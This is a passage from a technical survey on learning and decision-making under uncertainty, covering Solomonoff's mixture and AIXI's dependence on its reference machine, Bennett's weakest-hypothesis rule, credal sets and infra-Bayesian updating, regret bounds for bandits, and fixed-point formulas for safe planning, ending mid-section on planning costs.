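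The mixture predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s very well if some program generates it. Leike and Hutter report that it makes at most K errors, where K is the length in bits of the shortest such program. The argument is simple for programs that give definite predictions. At each step, the agent predicts the bit on which programs with at least half the remaining weight agree. If the prediction is wrong, all of those programs drop out, so the remaining weight falls by at least half. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−K), because the shortest program that generates the sequence has that weight and never drops out. The weight can therefore halve at most K times. If a 500-bit program generates the sequence, the agent makes at most 500 errors, however long the sequence is.

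Here the predictions come entirely from the weights. Whatever the agent has seen so far, some program produces the same record and continues with 0, and another produces it and continues with 1, so the surviving set never excludes either bit.

K depends on the *reference machine*, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Any universal machine can simulate any other if its program begins with a suitable translator, so changing the machine changes both K and the bound on errors by at most a constant, which doesn't depend on the sequence being predicted. But this constant can be large. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that one can choose a machine on which every program has more than m bits, and the bound then guarantees nothing about the first m predictions.

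All this assumes realizability. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) states that the simplest correct model will come to dominate the posterior if the process that generated the data is computable. The mixture is wrong at every step on a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one it predicts. By the bound on errors, no program can generate this sequence, so it is outside the class. Goldin and Wegner insisted that real environments might be uncomputable, and the bound does not limit an agent's errors in such an environment. Some theories use sets of distributions to deal with environments that an agent cannot describe. Realizability also fails easily among agents that predict each other, since an exact model of an agent that uses the mixture would have to compute the mixture.

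### AIXI and the choice of machine

Marcus Hutter introduced the theoretical agent AIXI in 2000 as a model of ideal general intelligence. At each step, AIXI acts and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards according to the mixture, usually giving later rewards less weight. AIXI is not computable, but Hutter and others proved that it has several attractive properties.

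Changing the reference machine has only a limited effect on prediction, but Leike and Hutter show that it can ruin AIXI. For any *policy* (a computable rule for choosing actions), however bad, they construct an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever, an outcome they call "hell". They then choose a small number ε and define a new mixture that gives this environment a weight of ½ and the original mixture a weight of ε/2. After rescaling, the environment has a probability of 1/(1 + ε). They call the result a *dogmatic prior*.

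Suppose ε is 0.1, and the original mixture gives the policy an expected value of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If AIXI follows the policy, it expects 0.2. If it does anything else, it goes to hell with a probability of 10/11, so even perfect rewards in the remaining cases would give it only 1/11, or about 0.09. AIXI therefore follows the policy. As long as it does, both parts of the new mixture make the same predictions, so their probabilities stay at 10/11 and 1/11, and experience never corrects AIXI.

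When an agent only predicts a sequence, a wrong program either loses weight or makes no further difference to the predictions. When an agent also acts, a wrong environment can keep its weight and still affect every decision, because it is wrong about actions the agent never takes. Similarly, the car in the driving example could not tell what it would have seen on other routes. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what the alternatives would do, and for those it keeps relying on its prior. An agent that only keeps a set of surviving environments could not rule out hell either.

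A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. The prior can make it stick to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which earns an average of ⅓, while random guessing would earn ½. If AIXI cares only about its next reward, it predicts well again, because later punishment does not matter to it. For an agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct a prior under which every policy is equally good. The machine that defines this prior scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, so the predicted observations do not depend on what the agent does.

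These results also affect measures of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed scoring a policy by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. But any computable policy, even "do nothing", gets almost the highest possible score under some reference machine. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

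Leike and Hutter consider the bad machines unnatural, but excluding them on that ground requires a good definition of a natural machine, and nobody has found one. One could require that the reference machine and some standard machine simulate each other with short translators, but choosing the standard machine raises the same problem. The requirement also might not exclude the dogmatic machine. With ε = 0.1, that machine needs only four extra bits to simulate the ordinary one, and the translator in the other direction can be short if the policy is simple.

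Exploration is a better remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its posterior and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Such an agent will sometimes test whether the threat of hell is real, which is disastrous if it is. Leike and Hutter make a related objection to an agent called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum on any reference machine, because it has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The problem disappears in some environments where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, provided it looks ever further ahead, but an agent that does not know whether its mistakes are reversible cannot rely on this.

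### Choosing the weakest hypothesis

Bennett concludes from AIXI's dependence on its machine that simplicity is the wrong criterion. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), he proposes choosing, from the hypotheses that fit the data, the one that rules out the least. As he puts it, "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary." A short statement can rule out a great deal, as in his example "all things are blue crabs".

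In Bennett's formalism, a *fact* is a set of states of the environment, and a *statement* is a set of facts that can all be true together. The *completions* of a statement are all the statements that contain it, including itself. The more completions a statement has, the *weaker* it is. A task consists of some incomplete statements, which serve as questions, and the completions of them that count as correct answers. A hypothesis is also a statement, and it fits a task if the completions it shares with the questions are exactly the correct answers. In one of Bennett's examples, a one-fact hypothesis and a two-fact hypothesis both fit the known cases, but the first is compatible with two of the example's six full descriptions and the second with four. Bennett's rule selects the two-fact hypothesis because it is weaker, whereas choosing the shortest would select the one-fact hypothesis.

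Like the instruction to keep the largest set of worlds, this rule avoids unnecessary commitments. But Bennett's learner keeps only one hypothesis, while an agent with a surviving set keeps every world that fits. The rule only counts completions and picks a hypothesis with the most, so it does not involve a greatest fixed point.

Bennett's argument for the rule also relies on counting. Suppose there are N statements beyond those that could answer the known questions, and a hypothesis allows k of them. He counts 2ᴺ ways the known task could be part of a larger one, and says the hypothesis carries over to 2ᵏ of them. If all are equally likely, its chance of success is 2ᵏ/2ᴺ. With N = 10, a hypothesis that allows six further statements has a chance of 1 in 16, and one that allows eight has a chance of 1 in 4. Nora Belrose later found a mistake in how the proof counted tasks. In *How to Build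 Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) credits her and gives a corrected proof with the same formula.

Bennett's proof depends mainly on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely. He argues that any other distribution would imply that the environment favors some goals over others. But a uniform distribution is also a prior, and often a poor one. For example, if all sequences of coin tosses are equally likely, past tosses give no information about the next. The proof also assumes that at least one hypothesis fits both the known examples and the larger task, which is a form of realizability. Bennett's disagreement with Solomonoff is therefore largely about which prior to use, and a proof that assumes one prior cannot settle it.

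### How small the experiments are

Bennett also compared the two rules in experiments on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the output, so each complete task had 16 correct strings, one for each possible input. In each trial, a program removed one bit position from all the strings to create the questions. It then chose between 4 and 14 of the correct strings as examples and computed both the weakest and the shortest hypothesis that fitted them. A hypothesis succeeded only if it reproduced all 16 strings and no others. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples, with fewer for the larger numbers because those trials took longer. The success rates were as follows.

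| Examples | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 14 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Bennett summarizes these results by saying that the weakest hypotheses generalized at 110 to 500 per cent of the rate of the shortest. Both ends of this range come from trials with six examples, where success was rare. The 500 per cent is 0.05 divided by 0.01, and rates this low can't be measured precisely with at most 256 trials. The 110 per cent is 0.11 divided by 0.10, a difference well within the margin of error. The results for 14 examples are much better evidence, because the weakest hypothesis succeeded more than twice as often as the shortest in both experiments, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But the learner had seen all but two of the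 16 strings in those trials, and the weakest hypothesis still failed in about a third of the addition trials and more than half of the multiplication trials.

The experiments support Bennett's rule for two tiny tasks in one formal language. They do not test Solomonoff's method, which averages the predictions of all the hypotheses that fit rather than using only the shortest. The 2025 thesis reports the same two experiments with the same figures.

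*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) argues further that complexity depends on the vocabulary used to describe something. If the vocabulary contains every possible fact, a single fact can express any hypothesis, so all hypotheses are equally short. Bennett's thesis explains why short hypotheses still often work well. Someone limited to 100 words would choose widely useful ones like "hot" and "wet" over "sultry", so in a well-chosen small vocabulary, short expressions tend to be weak ones. This is plausible, but the number of completions also depends on the vocabulary, so Bennett's own rule has the same problem when the vocabulary is limited.

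With some vocabularies, no hypothesis fits the task at all. Simmons (2024), in *A Reply to "Is Complexity An Illusion?"*, considers a learner that should label red boxes "red" and blue boxes "blue". He represents the two colours and the two labels by four facts, which combine into 16 hypotheses. He shows that none of them fits the task. A hypothesis in Bennett's formalism is a list of facts that must all hold, so it cannot express "if the box is red, say red; if it is blue, say blue" unless the vocabulary has a fact for that. Bennett answers that one can add a fact that distinguishes the two classes. This makes the task solvable, but whoever adds the fact must already know which distinction the learner will need.

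## Sets of probabilities for environments the agent cannot describe

Simmons's learner could not express its task because its vocabulary lacked one fact. An agent much smaller than its environment has the same problem on a larger scale. In the driving example, a world for T pictures has 2ᵀ − 1 entries, so writing down an arbitrary world for 40 pictures takes about a trillion bits. The car can consider only some worlds, and the true one may not be among them.

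Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, treat being unable to describe the environment as normal for agents in the physical world. An exact description would need an astronomically large number of states, and the environment is far more complex than the agent. The problem is worse when the environment contains other agents. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, imagine Alice and Bob playing a game, each assuming that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may not belong to it. So if Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's may have to be outside it, and Alice then faces an opponent she has not allowed for.

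### When the true world is missing

Suppose an agent watches a stream of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0, while people choose the odd-numbered ones in ways the agent cannot predict. The agent considers two hypotheses. The first is that even bits are 0 and odd bits are 1, and the second is that every bit is the toss of a fair coin.

As soon as an odd bit is 0, the agent must drop the first hypothesis, including the half that was right, which leaves only the coin. After a thousand even bits that were all 0, the agent still assigns probability ½ to the next even bit being 1. Pruning and reweighting cannot add a better hypothesis, because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis with prior probability 0 stays at 0.

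Someone could add a third hypothesis, that even bits are 0 and odd bits are fair coin tosses. The agent would then predict the even bits well, but it would also be wrongly certain that the odd bits are fair coin tosses. Suppose a better-informed person offers a bet that costs $1 and pays $3 if the next odd bit is 1, but makes the offer only when that bit will be 0. The agent expects to gain 50 cents on each bet but loses $1, and if no other hypothesis fits the record, it never learns why.

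The agent needs a way to state the regularity in the even bits without assuming anything about the odd ones. It cannot list all the worlds in which the even bits are 0, but it can describe the set of them in one short sentence. The difficulty is then making decisions with a set whose members have no probabilities.

### Ellsberg's urn and the worst case

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the probability q that it is black may be anything from 0 to ⅔. Each of four bets pays $100 if it wins.

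| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Expected winnings | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | $33 | $33 |
| B | black | $100 × q | $0 |
| C | red or yellow | $100 × (1 − q) | $33 |
| D | black or yellow | $67 | $67 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. No single value of q justifies both preferences if people maximize their expected winnings, because the first requires q to be less than ⅓ and the second requires it to be more than ⅓. Both preferences are justified if people instead maximize the lowest expected winnings over all possible values of q, which the last column gives for each bet.

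The set of distributions behind that column is a *credal set*, meaning a closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that it includes its boundary, and "convex" that it includes every mixture of its members. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, notes that these conditions cost nothing. The expected reward under a mixture lies between the expected rewards under its parts, so adding mixtures never changes the minimum. An agent with credal set C then chooses the action a with the highest value of

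min E_P[r(a)], taken over all distributions P in C,

where r(a) is the reward from a. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it from axioms about preferences in 1989. Their most distinctive axiom requires that an agent who is indifferent between two bets never object to letting a coin decide between them. A bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a worst case of $0. But if a fair coin decides which bet to make, the chance of winning is ½q + ½(⅔ − q) = ⅓ whatever q is, so the combination is worth $33. This works only if the contents of the urn cannot depend on how the coin lands.

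The set need not include every possibility. In the version of Ellsberg's experiment that Kosoy discusses, one urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and another has 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on the second urn less than one on the first, whichever colour they bet on. If they take the probability of red in the second urn to be between ½ − t and ½ + t, each bet on it is worth $100 × (½ − t). Someone who would pay at most $40 for either bet behaves as if t were 0.1.

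These experiments show how people choose, and a Bayesian may regard those choices as mistaken. The argument from missing worlds doesn't depend on the experiments, so it applies equally to a machine with no aversion to bets with unknown probabilities.

A credal set with only one distribution gives the ordinary Bayesian agent, since there is nothing to minimize over. At the other extreme, the credal set contains every distribution over the surviving worlds, and the lowest expected reward is the reward in the worst of those worlds. No average can be lower than that, and one of the distributions puts all its probability on that world.

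After its second reading, for example, the corridor robot with the exact sensor is in cell 2 or cell 5. Suppose one action earns 10 in cell 2 and nothing in cell 5, and another earns 4 in either cell. If the robot assigns probability ½ to each cell, the first action has an expected value of 5, so the robot chooses it. If the robot instead considers all distributions on the two cells, the first action's worst-case expected value is 0, so the robot chooses the second. If it considers only distributions that give cell 2 a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, the first action's worst-case expected value is 4.5, so the robot chooses the first again.

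### Hypotheses that leave things open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posted as Diffractor, developed *infra-Bayesianism* from 2020 onwards as a theory of learning based on sets of probability distributions. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a solution to the failure of realizability. A hypothesis may describe only part of the environment. For example, the hypothesis "every even bit is 0, and the odd bits may be anything" is the set of all probability distributions over infinite bit sequences in which each even bit is 0 with probability 1. The set is convex because any mixture of two distributions in it is also in it. The rule that defines the set is short, but the set includes distributions that no program can compute.

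If an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, this hypothesis guarantees it 75 out of 100 on average. The agent predicts 0 for the 50 even bits and gets them all right. For the 50 odd bits it tosses a coin and expects to get 25 right, provided the bits don't depend on the coin tosses. The agent refuses the bet that ruined the Bayesian, because under some distribution in the set the next odd bit is certain to be 0.

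An agent may also have several hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to combine them. If the agent has a probability for each hypothesis, it can average their worst-case values. If it has no basis for such probabilities, it takes the union of the sets and uses the worst-case value over that union. Suppose the agent considers both "even bits are 0" and "anything may happen", and predicts 0 for an even bit. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this prediction is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. With the union it is worth 0, because the second set contains the first, so the union is just the second set.

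### Updating without abandoning the plan

An agent can abandon a good plan if it learns in the obvious way, by conditioning every distribution in the set on what it observes. Suppose someone draws a ball from the earlier urn with 30 red balls and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives $100. If it isn't, the agent may bet $100 on red or on black.

Before the draw, planning to bet on black amounts to bet D, with a worst case of $67. Planning to bet on red amounts to bet C, with a worst case of $33, so the agent plans to bet on black. It then learns that the ball is not yellow. The conditional probability of red is now ⅓ / (⅓ + q), which is at least ⅓, while that of black is q / (⅓ + q), which could be 0. The agent therefore switches to red. This is *dynamic inconsistency*, because the agent abandons its plan after learning something the plan already allowed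 for.

Infra-Bayesianism avoids it by keeping a record of what the agent would have received on the branches that did not happen. Aryal and colleagues set out a version for finitely many outcomes. Its basic object is an *a-measure*, a pair (λμ, b) in which μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is an extra amount called the *offset*. The value of a plan with reward f is λ·E_μ[f] + b, and a belief is a set of a-measures, over which the agent again takes the minimum. Let L be the set of histories that agree with a new observation. The update keeps the part of λμ that lies on L, without rescaling it yet, and replaces b by

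b + λ × (the contribution to expected reward from histories outside L).

In the urn, the agent hears "not yellow" and keeps the unscaled probabilities ⅓ for red and q for black. The offset is $100 × (⅔ − q), the agent's expected winnings from a yellow ball. A bet on red is now worth $100 × (⅓ + ⅔ − q), which is $33 in the worst case. A bet on black is worth $100 × (q + ⅔ − q), which is $67 for every q, so the agent keeps to its plan of betting on black.

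The same holds in general. For each distribution, the part on the observed branch plus the offset equals the whole plan's initial expected reward. The minimum is over the same set, so the ranking of plans cannot change. A final step rescales all values so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1, which does not change the ranking. With only one distribution, the offset is the same for every choice, so it drops out and the update becomes Bayes' rule. The update is also linear, so an implementation need only store the corner points of the set, which in the urn are q = 0 and q = ⅔.

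If a yellow ball pays nothing, the offset is 0, and an agent that hears "not yellow" should bet on red. Consistency can thus make two agents with the same evidence and options bet differently because of money that neither can still win, which some will find unacceptable. Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, model such decisions as a game against a bookie who picks a distribution from the set. If the bookie has to pick before the draw, betting on black is the safest plan for the agent that gets $100 for yellow. If he can wait until the agent hears "not yellow", red is safer. A real urn is filled before the draw, which supports using the offset, but conditioning makes more sense against an opponent who can change his behaviour later.

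None of this uses greatest fixed points. The credal set for the bit stream has the same motivation as Goldin and Wegner's proposal, but, like the surviving set, it is an intersection of separate conditions, in this case one for each even bit. An environment agrees with a hypothesis, in Appel and Kosoy's definition, if the hypothesis permits the distribution of the next observation after every finite history and for every action. The definition could instead require that the next observation obey the hypothesis and that the rest of the environment's behaviour again agree with it. The greatest fixed point of that condition would be the same set, but the definition by finite histories makes it unnecessary. The update is ordinary induction because it computes each belief from the previous one.

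*When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) considers another kind of fixed point. It proves theorems about rules that update credal sets repeatedly, and is motivated by training processes that fail to settle on one solution. If repeated updates settle on a set, that set is a fixed point of the update rule, but not necessarily the greatest one.

### Learning which hypothesis holds

A partial hypothesis is useful only if the agent can discover that it is true. Kosoy studies this with *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms. A hypothesis assigns a credal set to each arm. In every round the agent picks an arm, an imagined adversary picks a distribution from the true hypothesis's set for that arm, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. The adversary's choice may depend on the whole history. Kosoy stresses that the adversary only represents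 caution about what the agent cannot quantify and need not be a real opponent.

The *regret* after N rounds is N times the best worst-case reward that the true hypothesis allows, minus the agent's expected total reward. It compares the agent with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. Kosoy proves that her algorithm's regret grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

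One of Kosoy's examples, which she calls extremely simplistic, is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of their trips and the expected traffic on a third road, which crosses both routes, are constant but unknown. How the residents divide their trips can change from day to day and may depend on the lights. In the worst case they all take the route with the longer expected wait, so the safest setting makes the two waits equal. The algorithm has to learn the two constants, but it doesn't have to predict how the residents will divide their trips.

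The theorem assumes that each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of each arm, and does so by equations. This excludes inequalities such as "this arm pays at least 0.7 on average", and Kosoy reports that simple cases of this kind often have poor bounds. A finite list of numbers must identify each hypothesis and enter the equations linearly. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome and must not change too steeply with it. The bound also gets worse if the solutions to the equations barely reach into the range of possible outcomes. A tiny shift can then greatly change which solutions lie in that range, as with a line that barely cuts into a disc.

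Kosoy's algorithm combines pessimism with optimism. It selects the hypothesis with the highest worst-case reward among those that the outcomes have not yet excluded. It plays the best arm under that hypothesis until the average outcome is informative, then discards the hypotheses that fit this average badly. If the selected hypothesis predicted too high a reward, the low outcomes are evidence against it.

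Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to hypotheses with any convex sets and give conditions that determine when regret can grow no faster than N raised to some power below 1. Their method continually estimates the environment using a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits reliably if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds disagree with it. Total wealth stays constant, so no bettor can profit forever, and the odds must eventually agree with the true hypothesis. But the odds can agree with a true hypothesis and still overestimate the reward. For example, if the hypothesis guarantees at least 0.7 from an arm whose actual reward is 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 is too high but never conflicts with the hypothesis. To correct this, Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the market's estimate of the reward is too high.

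For tasks that consist of repeated episodes with finitely many states and actions, they reduce the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T, where T is the number of episodes. For a million episodes, that is a reduction from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants that depend on the size of the task. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient. They suggest self-driving cars as a possible application, because physical laws and common habits only partly predict what other drivers will do. But the theorem assumes that every episode starts from the same state, so a crash in one has no effect on the next. This assumption rules out the irreversible mistakes that made exploration dangerous for AIXI.

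Kosoy and Pathak prove that a learner can achieve √T regret in polynomial time if the arms and outcomes form balls in Euclidean space, the reward is linear, and the constraints are linear equations whose solution sets cut through the outcome ball by some margin instead of just touching its edge. No learner can do better here, apart from logarithmic factors. A simpler version of their learner plays one arm for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. If the average falls outside its current estimate of what can happen, the learner enlarges that estimate. It may never discover some possibilities that the true hypothesis allows, but this does no harm because the adversary never uses them. Several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm for them. A small agent can therefore learn partial hypotheses efficiently in some cases,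 but not in general.

### Pessimism, dilation and the choice of the set

The most common complaint about the minimum is that it makes an agent act as though its environment were hostile. Appel and Kosoy reply that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis also exploits environments that are not hostile. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent's average reward must come close to the highest worst-case value that any of them guarantees. For example, if every bit in the stream is 0, then "even bits are 0" and "all bits are 0" are both true. The first guarantees 75 correct predictions out of 100 and the second guarantees all 100, so an agent with low regret on both must eventually predict nearly every bit correctly. But if the odd bits follow a favorable pattern that no hypothesis describes, the guarantee remains at 75.

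Aryal and colleagues report that their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents in an environment with unquantifiable uncertainty. This shows that one can build such an agent for simple problems. It does not answer the complaint, because the agent maximizes its worst-case reward and the test measured only worst-case performance.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) start from AIXI and arrive at the same minimum in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. When an environment in AIXI's mixture may stop producing observations, they treat the missing probability as ignorance rather than as a chance of death. Suppose a hypothesis gives the next bit a probability of 0.3 of being 0 and 0.5 of being 1, and leaves 0.2 unassigned. The probability of a 1 then lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and a cautious agent values a $1 bet on it at 50 cents. If rewards are never negative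 and can be 0, this gives AIXI's usual values, because in the worst case the agent receives no further reward, just as if it had died. Wyeth and Hutter study how to value plans and whether a program can approximate those values from below, but they do not bound regret. They also say that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism.

Another objection concerns *dilation*, in which evidence makes uncertainty wider. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from an urn with red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and let p be the probability of red. The agent hears "match" if the results are heads and red or tails and black, and "no match" otherwise. Before the message, the probability of heads is exactly ½. Afterward it is p if the agent heard "match" and 1 − p if it heard "no match", so after either message it could be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent conditions every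 distribution in its set, it will then refuse to pay $40 for a bet that pays $100 if the coin landed heads, though it would have bought the bet before the message, and it might even pay not to hear the message.

The offset solves the practical part of this problem. Buying the bet whichever message arrives is worth $10 for every p. After "match", buying is still worth $10 once the agent includes the offset from "no match". Refusing could be worth −$20, because if p is 1, the bet the agent would have bought after "no match" was certain to lose. So the agent buys. Its conditional probabilities still spread out, but the spread no longer changes its decision. Other update rules behave differently, and according to *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), two of the standard alternatives, Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule, can contradict each other about whether evidence widens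 or narrows uncertainty.

The choice of the set is harder to defend. If it is too large, the agent may never learn. Suppose it contains every prior over the bias of a coin. However many heads the agent sees, some prior in the set put so much weight on a strong bias towards tails that it still gives heads a low probability, and the probability of heads on the next toss still ranges from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*, and Bradley argues that it need not trouble defenders of imprecise probabilities. The learners with regret bounds avoid it by starting with many hypotheses and discarding those that fit badly, so they can learn without narrowing the set inside each hypothesis. A set can also be too large to guide action. If it includes, for each policy, a world that gives no reward for following that policy, then all policies have the same worst case.

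Realizability requires at least one hypothesis to permit what the environment actually does, so it fails again if the hypotheses are too narrow. Suppose a fault randomly turns one even bit in a thousand into a 1. The hypothesis "every even bit is 0" is then false, and its regret bound no longer applies. The weaker hypothesis "each even bit is 0 with probability at least 0.99" would be true, but it is an inequality, so Kosoy's 2024 theorem does not cover it. Appel and Kosoy's framework does allow it, though how fast an agent can learn then depends on the other hypotheses in the class.

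## Choosing actions with a finite memory

Low average regret does not protect an agent that a single mistake can destroy. Such an agent has to work out beforehand which actions are safe in every world its observations have not ruled out. This planning requires a fixed point, because whether the agent is safe now depends on whether it will still be safe after its next observation. Computing the set of remaining worlds did not require one, because each world was kept or ruled out independently of the others.

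### Staying safe and reaching a goal

Suppose the environment has finitely many hidden states, and let K be the set of states the agent has not ruled out. Write K[a, o] for the updated set after action a and observation o, and call o possible if this set is not empty. Let G contain every state that is not a disaster, and let T contain the goal states. The surviving sets from which the agent can stay in G forever are

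Safe = νX. {K : K ⊆ G, and some action a gives K[a, o] ∈ X for every possible o}.

The surviving sets from which it is certain to reach T, and to know that it has arrived, are

Reach = μX. {K : K ⊆ T, or some action a gives K[a, o] ∈ X for every possible o}.

Here X is a collection of surviving sets, and νX and μX stand for the greatest and least fixed points of the rule that turns X into the collection in braces. The agent chooses its action but not the observation, so it needs at least one action for which every possible observation is acceptable.

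Alpay and Sarıoğlu (2026), in *Value-Refined Modal Fixed-Point Semantics with Certified Choice and Public Share-Alike Certificates*, study the safety formula for states rather than surviving sets. They start with all states and repeatedly remove every disaster and every state with no action that is sure to lead to a remaining state, until no more can be removed. Any action that is sure to stay inside the final set is a *certified choice*, and an agent that takes only certified choices stays safe forever. The result also holds for surviving sets, because one can treat each as a single state of a larger system.

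### A boiler of unknown type

A hypothetical robot has to run a boiler that is either type A or type B. The types look alike, and at every step the robot must open either a red valve or a blue one. The red valve wrecks a type A boiler and the blue valve wrecks a type B boiler, but otherwise nothing changes.

The safety calculation starts with all seven nonempty subsets of {A, B, wreck}. The first round removes the four that contain the wreck, leaving {A}, {B} and {A, B}. The second round keeps {A} because the blue valve leads back to {A}, and {B} because the red valve leads back to {B}. It removes {A, B} because either valve might cause a wreck. The third round removes nothing, so the robot can guarantee that it avoids a wreck exactly when it knows the type.

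If we apply the formula to states instead, A and B both count as safe because each has a harmless valve. That answer is correct for a robot that can see the type, but it would get one that cannot destroyed.

Suppose the robot can now read a plate under the cover, which takes one step and does no harm. From {A, B}, reading the plate leads to {A} or {B}, and both are safe, so {A, B} is safe again. The robot's only certified choice there is to read the plate before touching a valve.

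The least fixed point would be useless here because it is empty, as it was for the four-state system. For goals, however, we need the least fixed point rather than the greatest. Suppose the robot wants one tank of hot water, which it gets by opening the right valve once. Starting from nothing, the rule for Reach first adds the set in which the water is ready, then {A} and {B}, and then {A, B} if there is a plate to read. If both valves were jammed, the least fixed point would correctly contain neither {A} nor {B}. The greatest would wrongly contain both, because a robot that knows the type can keep reading the plate and remain in the same set forever.

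Acting therefore requires both kinds of fixed point, though not necessarily coinduction. Because the two are dual, we can define the lost sets inductively and take the safe sets to be the rest. A set is lost if it contains a disaster, or if every action has some possible observation that leads to a lost set. Without the plate, {A, B} becomes lost in the second round, by the same calculation as before. A planner cannot avoid the dependence of one surviving set on others.

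### When the robot is 99 per cent sure

The safety formula ignores how likely each type is. Suppose the robot gives type A a probability of 0.99, values a working boiler at 100 and a wreck at 0, and wants to maximize expected value. Without a plate, it opens the blue valve, for an expected value of 99. This is better than opening the red one, but the safety formula gives no basis for choosing either valve, because {A, B} is already lost.

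With a plate, maximizing expected value compares less well. If reading the plate lowers the payoff by 2, the robot expects 98 from reading it and 99 from opening the blue valve at once. It skips the plate, and about one in a hundred such robots wrecks its boiler. If a wreck is worth −1,000 instead of 0, opening the blue valve at once is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, so the robot reads the plate. The two agents agree whenever a wreck is worth less than −100.

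A robot that requires certainty would read the plate even if the probability of type B were one in a billion. If it also allows that the plate might be wrong, it is helpless, because no reading can narrow the possibilities to one type. Like Lewis's theory of knowledge, the safety formula is useful only to an agent that has already ruled out some possibilities before it starts.

### Discounting removes the choice

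Agents that collect rewards usually give later ones less weight. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, a reward loses a fraction 1 − γ of its value for every step of delay. The worst-case value V(K) of a surviving set then satisfies the *Bellman equation*

V(K) = max over a of [r(K, a) + γ · min over possible o of V(K[a, o])],

where r(K, a) is the immediate reward. A Bayesian version replaces K with a posterior and the minimum with an average.

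The equation defines V in terms of itself, but it has only one bounded solution, so there is no need to choose between a least and a greatest one. Suppose V and W are both bounded solutions, and let D be the smallest number such that they never differ by more than D. For any action, the two minimums differ by at most D, and multiplying by γ reduces this to γD. Taking the best action cannot increase the difference, so V and W never differ by more than γD. Hence D ≤ γD, and since γ < 1, D must be 0.

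For example, suppose a robot that knows its boiler's type earns 1 at every step and γ is 0.9. The equation becomes V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. If we start from 0 and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, we get 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, rising towards 10. Starting from 100, we get 91, 82.9, 75.61 and so on, falling towards 10. Induction, which builds up from below, and coinduction, which cuts down from above, therefore give the same answer.

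Without the discount, the value equation can again have more than one solution. If the robot with jammed valves reads the plate forever, the equation is V = V, which every number solves. The least non-negative solution, 0, is the sensible one. With γ = 0.9, the equation is V = 0.9V, and only 0 solves it.

But discounting cannot replace the safety formula. If γ is 0.9, a penalty of 1,000 that arrives 100 steps from now counts for less than 0.03 today, so an agent may accept certain disaster later for a small gain now. Alpay and Sarıoğlu therefore use the greatest fixed point to find the safe states first, and then use the unique solution to compare discounted costs among certified choices only. They also give a rule for stopping early. If applying the equation once more would change no value by more than ε, every value is already within ε/(1 − γ) of the correct one. For γ = 0.9 and a change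 of 0.01, the error is at most 0.1.

### The cost of planning with surviving sets

An environment with n hidden states has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of states, and in the worst case a planner must consider all of them. That is 1,023 sets for ten states and 1,048,575 for twenty. If each hidden state is a combination of ten on/off switches, there are 1,024 states, and the number of nonempty sets has 309 digits.

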